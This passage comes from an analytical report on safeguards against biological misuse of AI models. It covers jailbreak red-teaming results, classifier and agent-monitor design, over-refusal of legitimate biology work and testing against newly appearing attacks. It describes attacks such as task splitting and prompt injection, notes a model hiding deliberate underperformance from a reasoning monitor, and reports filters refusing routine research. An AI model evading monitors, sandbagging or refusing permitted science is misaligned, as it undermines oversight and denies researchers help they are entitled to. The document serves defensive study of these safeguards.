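The usefulness of the answers matters because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A tester who counted only whether the model replied would have rated both attacks fully successful. Anthropic's graders instead count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many of the criteria for a detailed answer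 as an unprotected model's answer does.

This effect is not a dependable defence. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another attack that damages the model's abilities less. UK AISI also reports that its own universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The same test has to measure over-refusal, because a system that blocked every question about biology would score perfectly on the other three measures. SecureBio used its BioTIER benchmark to test GPT-6 Astra on both harmful and harmless requests. According to OpenAI, the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

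The remaining 17.1% were answers to direct requests, since the benchmark did not search for a jailbreak. Some of these answers may have been harmless, as SecureBio noted in its assessment of the earlier model that answers to such requests vary considerably in risk. OpenAI and SecureBio may also disagree about which answers are acceptable. Still, a system that resists elaborate attacks can answer some risky, undisguised questions, so testers should try undisguised questions first.

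### Results for the newer classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | Production traffic refused |
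|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The previous version in the table is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, and it already refused much less than the original 0.38%. Four of its 13 high-risk jailbreaks worked on all eight questions, and finding one of these took 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody found any in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system.

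The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the previous version still added about 23% to the cost of running a model, the final one would add less than 1%. A developer that considered such protection too expensive in 2025 would now have much less reason to reject it on cost.

The gain in robustness is less certain. The evidence suggests that the final version was better protected than the previous one, but it doesn't show by how much. The two versions had 14 high-risk jailbreaks between them, and the final one received about 22% of the combined attempts. If they were equally robust, the final version would still have had one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers partway through the series, which makes the comparison imperfect.

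The result from 1,736 hours of red-teaming has a similar limit. If red-teamers like these found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, a campaign of this length with no success would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average search time below about 580 hours. That is a strong result for those red-teamers, but better attackers might need far less time. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

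An average refusal rate can also hide the effect on scientists. If 1% of conversations involve advanced biology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system blocks 5% of those conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a developer should measure over-refusal among biologists as well as among all users.

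### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real.

Blocking every flagged conversation would deny about 10,000 people a legitimate answer. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take staff more than 800 hours. Raising the classifier's threshold for flagging would reduce this workload but let more of the ten harmful conversations through.

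A second, slower check is a better solution. Suppose a more capable model reviews the flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 harmless conversations and eight or nine harmful ones remain, and staff could read all of them in a day or so. However, the system now catches about 86% of the harmful conversations instead of 95%, because the second check misses some that the first one flagged.

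Running the cheaper check first keeps the total cost down. If the second check costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first, running it on every conversation would cost 100 times as much as the first check. Running it only on the 10,000 flagged conversations adds 10% to the cost of the first check.

Having a second check also allows the first to be much more sensitive. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million conversations, but the complete system refuses only 0.05%, or 5,000. Refusing everything the probe escalates would make the product unusable.

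The rarity of misuse also makes some published accuracy figures easy to misread. OpenAI reports that 64.7% of the items ChatGPT agent's second monitor flagged in one test were harmful or risky enough to block. But OpenAI had filled the test set with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The share could be quite different in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are far rarer but most harmless ones are easier to recognise. The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful items in the test. This figure is more useful for comparing systems because it doesn't depend directly on how common misuse is, although it still depends on how hard the examples are.

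The figure of ten harmful conversations is invented, and nobody knows the real number. If there were 1,000, the first classifier would catch 950, and about one alarm in 12 would be real. Developers that review their alarms can learn roughly how common detectable misuse is, but not how much misuse the classifier missed.

### Red-teaming campaigns

ChatGPT agent is an early example of a system that was tested thoroughly before release. Besides the 16 specialists, OpenAI brought in UK AISI and gave it much more access than an ordinary attacker would have. OpenAI later said that the institute's team could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and a helpful-only version of the model, and could read the company's internal policies on biological misuse and the monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the team could test others separately.

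The institute found seven universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI patched all of them before release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. This was useful work, but the count doesn't show whether the testers found nearly every jailbreak or stopped with many left to find. The time it takes to find a new universal jailbreak after the patches is a better guide to how well the released system resists them.

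| System | Testers and effort | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 16 specialists with relevant PhDs | 16 attempts above OpenAI's internal risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | UK AISI, with privileged access | Seven universal jailbreaks, patched before release |
| Anthropic's final classifier system | Bounty participants, 1,736 hours | One high-risk jailbreak, none universal |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's automated attackers, at least 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks for hacking help, followed by repairs |
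| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The figure of 16 attempts above the threshold comes from VentureBeat. Such an attempt isn't necessarily a universal jailbreak, so the first two rows measure different things.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied much more on automation. The automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours, or one graphics processor running for almost 23 years, counting only the model under attack and not the models attacking it. OpenAI's attackers could often use Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal policies, which should have made weaknesses easier to find. GPU-hours can't be compared with human effort, because one GPU-hour may contain thousands of nearly identical attempts or a few good ones.

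OpenAI does not say how many people at the four private organisations took part or how many hours they spent, so their lack of success is hard to judge. They did have useful access, including feedback on which layer had blocked an attempt. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it got the model to do something OpenAI's policies prohibit and left the model capable enough to be useful. This definition is sensible, but OpenAI explains the capability check in detail only for hacking.

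In one test of refusal training, OpenAI sent its models difficult jailbreak prompts without any of the outer safeguards. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model had learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks.

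A high score on single prompts is also weaker evidence that a safeguard will stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 97.3% chance of failing, 50 attempts would all fail only about 25% of the time. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt within a set limit fails. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

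### How long an expert needs

UK AISI compared how long an expert needed to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first took about 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects a beginner to need far longer.

This progress is real but uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports that breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

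More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

Seven hours may still seem very short, because OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumes that someone would need the model's help for weeks or months, and a delay of one working day hardly matters to such a project. Seven hours is also the time for an expert attacker, but a serious group might recruit or pay one.

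The delay is more valuable than it first appears because testers can fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, while each failed attempt by a real attacker gives the company another chance to notice. A beginner who cannot develop a new method would also have to wait for someone else to publish one. The institute says strong defences on the best models can delay easy, widespread misuse while governments prepare for it.

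Hours of human work may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, finding another jailbreak depends more on computing power and on how many attempts an account can make before someone stops it.

The institute's record of finding a universal jailbreak in every system covers models up to October 2025. Newer safeguards may have made jailbreaks take longer to find, but *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story from May 2026 reprinted by The Indian Express, reports that the institute still found major gaps in every leading model it tested. Its team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Journalists also watched the team get instructions for a biological weapon from a model that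 the newspaper agreed not to name.

### Tests by outsiders

Companies test their own models in different ways, but independent researchers can compare them by running the same attacks on each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four models. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques on each model, and another 500 chosen by experts. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

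| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These totals include any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, so they don't show the cost of getting help with biology. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this by describing Grok 4.5 as giving harmful information in every domain for $58. In the full results, experts found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, down from ten for Grok 4.3. xAI seems to have improved its biological safeguards while leaving other areas weak.

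GPT-5.6 Sol's result also shows how much the outer layers can matter. The model's refusal training stopped only 5.8% of OpenAI's difficult biology prompts, yet the complete product withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. The two sets of attacks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but classifiers probably provided much of the protection.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still succeed. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 combinations could still work. They also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these are often the most powerful. They describe their standard as a minimum, and rightly say that a company whose model fails it could copy defences that competitors already use.

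Gemini's result matters more because the model scored well on ABC-Bench. If Google DeepMind was wrong to place the model below its critical level, its safeguards would provide less protection against misuse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Press reports that summer gave a bleaker picture of all three companies. According to Digital Trends, Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts the highest success rate at 88%. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

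Cisco's findings and FAR.AI's can both be right. In a conversation, an attacker can adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI's attacks could not do. A jailbreak that gets one potentially dangerous answer may also fail on most other questions. The 88% figure shows that users can often get past safeguards, but not whether the answers were accurate or whether a beginner could have used them.

OpenAI responds to such findings by pointing to its other layers of safeguards. In its Astra card, the company says it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated help tailored to many steps. This is a reasonable answer to an isolated failure, but it is less convincing if people can get such responses in most conversations, because they could then get the repeated help too. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if it published how many useful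 responses an attacker typically gets before it suspends the account.

Companies also defend the gaps as necessary to keep their models useful. According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI executives have been reluctant to make ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers depend on it. Anthropic took a stricter approach, and Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Vetted access would have solved this only if the researchers had obtained it before the outbreak began.

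A narrow jailbreak can have large consequences even when testers find no universal one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model the following month. A government worried about one dangerous capability may reasonably care more about a single jailbreak than about how well safeguards hold on average across a whole domain, so developers should test the most dangerous tasks separately.

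## Safeguards for models that act through tools

Most of the attacks in the previous section were conversations, in which safeguards checked a typed request and the model's reply. An agent can do harm even when both look harmless. Agents are already commonly misused for hacking. In most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the work instead of just answering questions.

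### What a chat safeguard misses

A classifier trained on conversations looks for dangerous requests and answers. But much of an agent's trajectory consists of commands, file names, code and program output. The meaning of a command depends on the steps around it. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of copying images, which may be a backup or part of a theft.

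*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice when the user has authorised it only to check the invoice. The supplier and amount are correct, but the payment is unauthorised. To test whether guard models (ready-made safety classifiers) detect such problems, Jiao and Anderson built pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. The only difference was that one trajectory in each pair lacked some information about the tool the agent called, which made the call unsafe. Three open guard models did no better than chance at identifying the unsafe trajectory. They were right more than 70% of the time when the difference was openly harmful content.

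The agent may also split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps itself, by turning a broad goal into a list of smaller tasks. A classifier that checks only the user's messages does not check that list.

### A model alone and inside an agent

If splitting a goal weakens refusals, a model should refuse less often inside an agent than on its own. *BioVeil MATRIX* (May 2026) presents this lower refusal rate as a main finding, but its experiments don't quite test for it.

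For the refusal test, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin gave ten kinds of request with potential for misuse to two biological agents (Biomni and K-Dense Analyst) and three chatbots (ChatGPT 5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1). They scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a redirection to safety, to 3, for something resembling a usable workflow. The agents refused none of their 20 requests, and half of their responses scored 3. The chatbots refused 23 of their 30 requests.

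Grok gave five of the seven chatbot responses that were not refusals, so refusal rates differ a lot between models even without an agent. The researchers used public web versions and could not see the instructions or safety checks behind them. The agents may have refused less often because they split requests into steps, but they may also have had weaker safety instructions or a more permissive underlying model.

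The researchers tested one model, Biomni-R0, both alone and inside Biomni's agent software, but only on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. It answered 74.6% correctly alone and 78.5% in the agent. In the agent, it correctly answered nearly half of the questions it had missed alone, or about 12% of the total. Since the score rose by only 3.9 points, it must also have missed about 8% of the total that it had answered correctly alone. The agent could search the web and the questions are public, so it may have looked up some answers. The comparison shows a small gain in capability and did not measure refusals.

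A direct test would send the same requests to the same model, alone and inside the agent, with the same safety instructions. The scaffold could make the model less cautious or more cautious. In RAND's study of biological tools, a scaffold made Claude Opus 4.7 more cautious.

### A theft in four ordinary steps

Suppose a school has an AI agent that can read calendars, search shared folders and send email. A pupil asks it for help with Friday's physics exam. The agent looks up the exam, lists the files the physics teacher changed this week, converts one to PDF and emails it to the pupil's private address. Each of these actions has everyday, legitimate uses, but together they look like the theft of an exam paper.

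A monitor can combine the evidence by estimating how much more common each step is in a theft than in ordinary use. The odds that a run is a theft might start at 1 to 1,000, and each step multiplies them by that step's ratio.

| Step | Times more common in a theft | Probability of theft from this step alone | Probability from all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the exam | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
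| List the teacher's recent files | 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Convert a file to PDF | 3 | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| Email it to a private address | 10 | 1.0% | 37.5% |

If the school sets the limit for staff review of a run at 10%, the sequence passes it at the fourth step, although no single step comes close. The monitor must check this before the email goes out. With a 5% limit, it would raise the alarm one step earlier but would also interrupt more pupils who were only saving revision notes.

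The numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes each step is independent evidence. Steps that often occur together in innocent runs should count for less.

The teacher might take the same four steps to finish the paper at home, and only the account in the log would be different.

### Building a trajectory monitor

The log behind such a monitor records every message in order and whether the user, the agent or a tool sent it. For biological work, the Frontier Model Forum proposes also looking for signals in code and data access. Some developers add the model's private reasoning to the log. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* found that monitors did modestly worse without it. But reasoning isn't fully reliable evidence, since GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor that read its reasoning.

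*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the log it reads, how often it checks, and how it scores what it reads. The paper's monitors are language models that give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, rather than multiplying odds as the school's monitor does. A monitor that reads the whole history weighs the earlier steps by judgement each time it scores a new one.

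Rereading the whole history after every message takes a lot of computation. In a run of 70 messages, a monitor that does this reads 2,485 messages (70 × 71 / 2), while one that reads each message once reads 70. Storing earlier results can reduce the computation, and so can checking less often. Checking every tenth message would cut the reading to 280 messages, but the agent could act before the next check. In each harmful run, Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. This stretch was typically ten messages long when a user had split up a task, but only two when a web page or email contained a hidden instruction (prompt injection). A check every ten messages would fall within a two-message stretch only one time in five.

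Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless run, a run with 200 checks has an 18% chance of being stopped (1 − 0.999^200). A false-alarm rate that hardly bothers chat users could make long agent tasks unreliable.

The developer must also decide when to involve a person. Pramod and colleagues set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a live system that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stops the agent automatically. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. If a developer is using OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends there. OpenAI expects the system to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks.

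Asking the user to approve an action makes sense when an agent may have misunderstood its instructions, but it offers no protection when the user is planning harm. For biological misuse, someone else has to review the action, such as a trained member of the developer's staff, and the agent may have to wait for that person. A developer could pause only the riskiest actions and let the agent continue with the rest.

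### Whole histories and single messages

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, monitors did better with more context. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with questions about biology and cybersecurity. Their monitor kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious past queries and judged them together rather than one at a time. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With the stored queries, a larger monitor improved from 0.71 to 0.86 and a smaller one from 0.76 to 0.79. The extra context seems to help most when the monitor is capable enough to reason about it. The method requires the developer to link all of a person's queries to one account.

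Pramod and colleagues made the comparison on agents, using about 6,200 transcripts. The table shows their results with a mid-sized open model as the monitor. The second and third columns of figures are for a false alarm rate of at most 10% on harmless runs. "On time" means the first alarm came between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split-up tasks | Harmful runs caught | Caught on time | AUC, prompt injection |
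|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Suspicious extracts from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

On split-up tasks, reading the history reduced the share of missed runs from about 22% to 4%. But the monitor that judged the tasks together performed close to chance on prompt injection, where the user's tasks are innocent. Judging the agent's actions worked on both kinds of attack, so it is the better choice for a developer that doesn't know which to expect.

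Showing a monitor more of an agent's history is not always enough to catch a hidden task. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread such a task over several code submissions. Monitors that were just shown more history missed it, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation. This matters less in biology than it would for bank transfers, since a developer would usually rather stop a dangerous project too early than too late. But an early alarm gives a reviewer little evidence to go on. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm occurred. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, though a company looking for suspicious accounts might want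 to know about failed attempts.

These results can't be applied directly to a commercial service. A false-alarm rate of 10% is 200 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final classifier system refused. Also, a single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, the tasks were not specifically biological, and no attacker adapted to the monitor.

Reading a model's internal activity might take fewer resources. Jiao and Anderson found that guard models that failed on unsafe tool calls still held the relevant information internally, and a simple probe could use it to rank up to 94% of the pairs correctly. They also trained a classifier on the internal activity of ordinary language models. On a 100-point measure that gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight, the classifier averaged 86.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. On benchmarks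 left out of training, its lead shrank to 65.7 against 61.1. A developer would therefore probably need to train it on examples of biological misuse by agents, which are rare. The classifier also judged only complete trajectories, so the test doesn't show whether it could stop a harmful run in time.

### Caution and usefulness in biology

Over-refusal is a problem for agents as well as chatbots. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to legitimate and hazardous work. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, most with data files attached. The 61 routine tasks, one of which resembles antivenom development, came from published research. The 46 red-team tasks were fictional, and their hazard became clear only when the agent analysed the data.

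Sixteen combinations of model and scaffold were each run three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous red-team tasks, and nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the safeguards were reacting to biological vocabulary in general.

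Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which block a request before it reaches the model. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. This improvement is small and based on few judgements, because the filters had blocked so many runs.

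*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biological research prompts, argues that refusal rate alone would give the wrong ranking in this setting. It also uses Youden's J, defined here as the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A perfect safeguard scores 1, and one that refuses at random scores 0. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless ones scores −0.10, while one that refuses 20% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.15, although the first refuses far more.

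GPT-6 Astra's refusals on BioTIER, SecureBio's benchmark of direct requests, give it a J of 0.78. Nearly every combination in BioSecBench-Refusal would have a negative J, but the models tested there are all older than Astra. Its routine tasks were also chosen to contain alarming vocabulary, and its hazardous ones were worded to avoid it, so a filter that relied on wording was bound to do badly. The 74% is not an estimate of how much of an ordinary biologist's work gets blocked. Still, the results show that a safeguard can handle plain requests well and fail when the evidence is in a file.

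### What blocked biologists do instead

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company American Wetware, who helped create the benchmark, describing his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". A researcher's September blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), calls Claude's safeguards erratic. In one week they blocked a basic question about DNA structure but let Claude discuss the genomes of dangerous viruses.

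The same researcher and an expert colleague asked several models to review the literature on a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Opus 5 answered, and the colleague gave it 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85%, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One person marked answers to one question, so this is weak evidence about which model is best, but it does show that a biologist refused by one model can get an answer from another. Developers can't monitor someone running an open-weight model on their own computer, so each unnecessary refusal may also reduce how much the developer can see of how people use AI in biology.

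Anthropic accepted many such refusals on purpose. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while work on the classifier continued. Anthropic removed most of these blocks in August, but said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

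Better classifiers can't remove all of these refusals, because some legitimate and harmful projects involve the same work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. To tell such projects apart, the AI developer needs to know who is asking.

### Vetted access and its costs

Developers propose vetted access as a remedy, which lets safeguards take the user's identity into account. In the school example, suppose the user has been identified as the physics teacher, so the odds of theft start at 1 to 100,000 instead of 1 to 1,000. The same four steps then raise the probability to only 0.6%, well below the limit for review, and the teacher can finish the paper without interruption. But if a pupil logs in with the teacher's password, the monitor won't flag the pupil either.

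OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. The institution must have safeguards that include controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims that arise from use in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion without a refund.

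A university or drug company can meet these conditions, but many legitimate users can't. A small start-up may have no one to run an insider-risk programme, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions with service agreements. For some defensive work, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* promises trusted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

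Credentials also can't show what someone intends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned several scientists who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Individual requests could have been legitimate, and Anthropic could not establish whether the researchers meant any harm. The warning sign was their concealment, which a check of qualifications would not have revealed. Developers monitoring approved users may therefore learn more from a sudden change in what an account works on, or a project that doesn't match the application, than from the word "virus" appearing in a request.

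### Where the safeguards have to be

Developers of biological tools could try to help prevent misuse by making the tools refuse risky jobs. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that such barriers were ineffective against current agents. The main safeguards therefore have to be where the agent can't alter them and where someone can follow the whole project.

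The best place to monitor an agent that runs on a closed model is the developer's own servers, because the model generates every command there, even if the command then runs on the user's computer. The company that supplies the scaffold can add a second layer by requiring permission before the agent uses a high-risk tool. Both layers can miss some activity. The developer sees a command's results only if they are returned to the model, and if a user divides a project between two companies' models, each company sees only part of the trajectory. When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, there may be no company able to monitor it, which leaves checks in the physical world, such as the screening of DNA orders.

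## Testing safeguards against attacks that appear after release

Before a model's release, testers have limited time and can try only the attacks they think of. After release, many more people can look for weaknesses, and some share what they find. The developer then needs to know how well its safeguards work against attacks invented after it built them, and how quickly it can repair a safeguard that fails.

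### Why a good score goes out of date

Attackers drop or change attacks that get blocked, so those that remain in use tend to be the ones current safeguards miss. In a small test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the open classifier LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of three kinds of disguised prompt that were not in its training data. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 72% figure is about nine points.

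A developer's own updates can also weaken a safeguard. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that stay the same while the model they read changes. In at least nine of its 30 attacked settings, the share of harmful items the probe caught in the targeted category fell by 10 percentage points or more.

The alarm threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks conversations correctly. Suppose harmful conversations score between 3 and 5, harmless ones score below 2, and the alarm goes off at 2.5. If an update lowers every score by 1, harmful conversations now score between 2 and 4, and those below 2.5 no longer set off the alarm. The probe still scores every harmful conversation above every harmless one, but the developer has to move the threshold.

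Products also change. Adding file uploads or a web browser to a chatbot creates a route for harmful text that the old test did not cover.

A test set becomes less informative over time because developers train their safeguards on known attacks. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A perfect score would show that the safeguards still block those jailbreaks, but it would be little evidence of how many new vulnerabilities there are.

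### Splitting attacks by date

Testers often shuffle all the attacks they have collected and hold back a random portion for the test. This makes the test too easy, because slightly different copies of one jailbreak end up in both the training and test data, which inflates the safeguard's score.

Splitting the attacks by date is more realistic. The developer picks a cutoff, such as the end of March, and builds the safeguard using only attacks known by then. It tests the safeguard on attacks that first appeared in April, May and June, and reports the results for each month separately at the same false-alarm rate. Then it moves the cutoff forward a month and repeats the test. The results show how well the safeguard performs on new attacks and how fast its performance declines.

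Testers have to date each attack from when it first appeared, because old jailbreaks can be reposted later. They also have to remove duplicates. The study of frozen probes reports eight pairs of items that were split across two sets meant to be separate, though the items in each pair differed only in capitalization and spacing.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) ran a test of this kind on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

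The rise in the miss rate probably understates how badly the detector did on new attacks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 methods, and popular old methods kept turning up in later months. If four in five of the later attacks reused a known method and the detector caught all of those, a 5.5% miss rate overall would mean it missed 27.5% of the new ones.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained every week on newly labelled examples caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. The result was the same whether people or the detector itself labelled the new examples, and labelling with the detector costs far less.

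Self-labelling works only while attacks change slowly. If a new method appears, the detector may label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues built a second check that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a model gives a harmful answer, the check separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, tries it with ten other harmful questions, and raises an alarm if it works across at least five kinds of harm. This check was less accurate overall than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it found some new attacks that the detector missed.

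These attacks were all single messages, and Piet and colleagues assumed the attackers did not know about the detector. A live safeguard would probably go out of date faster if attackers tested each attempt against it.

This testing is harder in biology because new universal jailbreaks are rare, at least for the best-defended systems. If testers find five in the three months after the cutoff and the safeguard stops all five, the success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). A developer can add attacks from other domains to get a larger sample, but must then assume that biological attacks change in similar ways.

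### The repair cycle

Once an attack works on a live product, the developer's staff have to find it, confirm it, fix the weakness and make sure it stays fixed. Each step needs its own measure, because total repair time alone wouldn't show where the delay is.

| Step | What staff do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the attack | Search logs and collect reports from bounties, threat intelligence and outsiders | Days from first successful use to detection |
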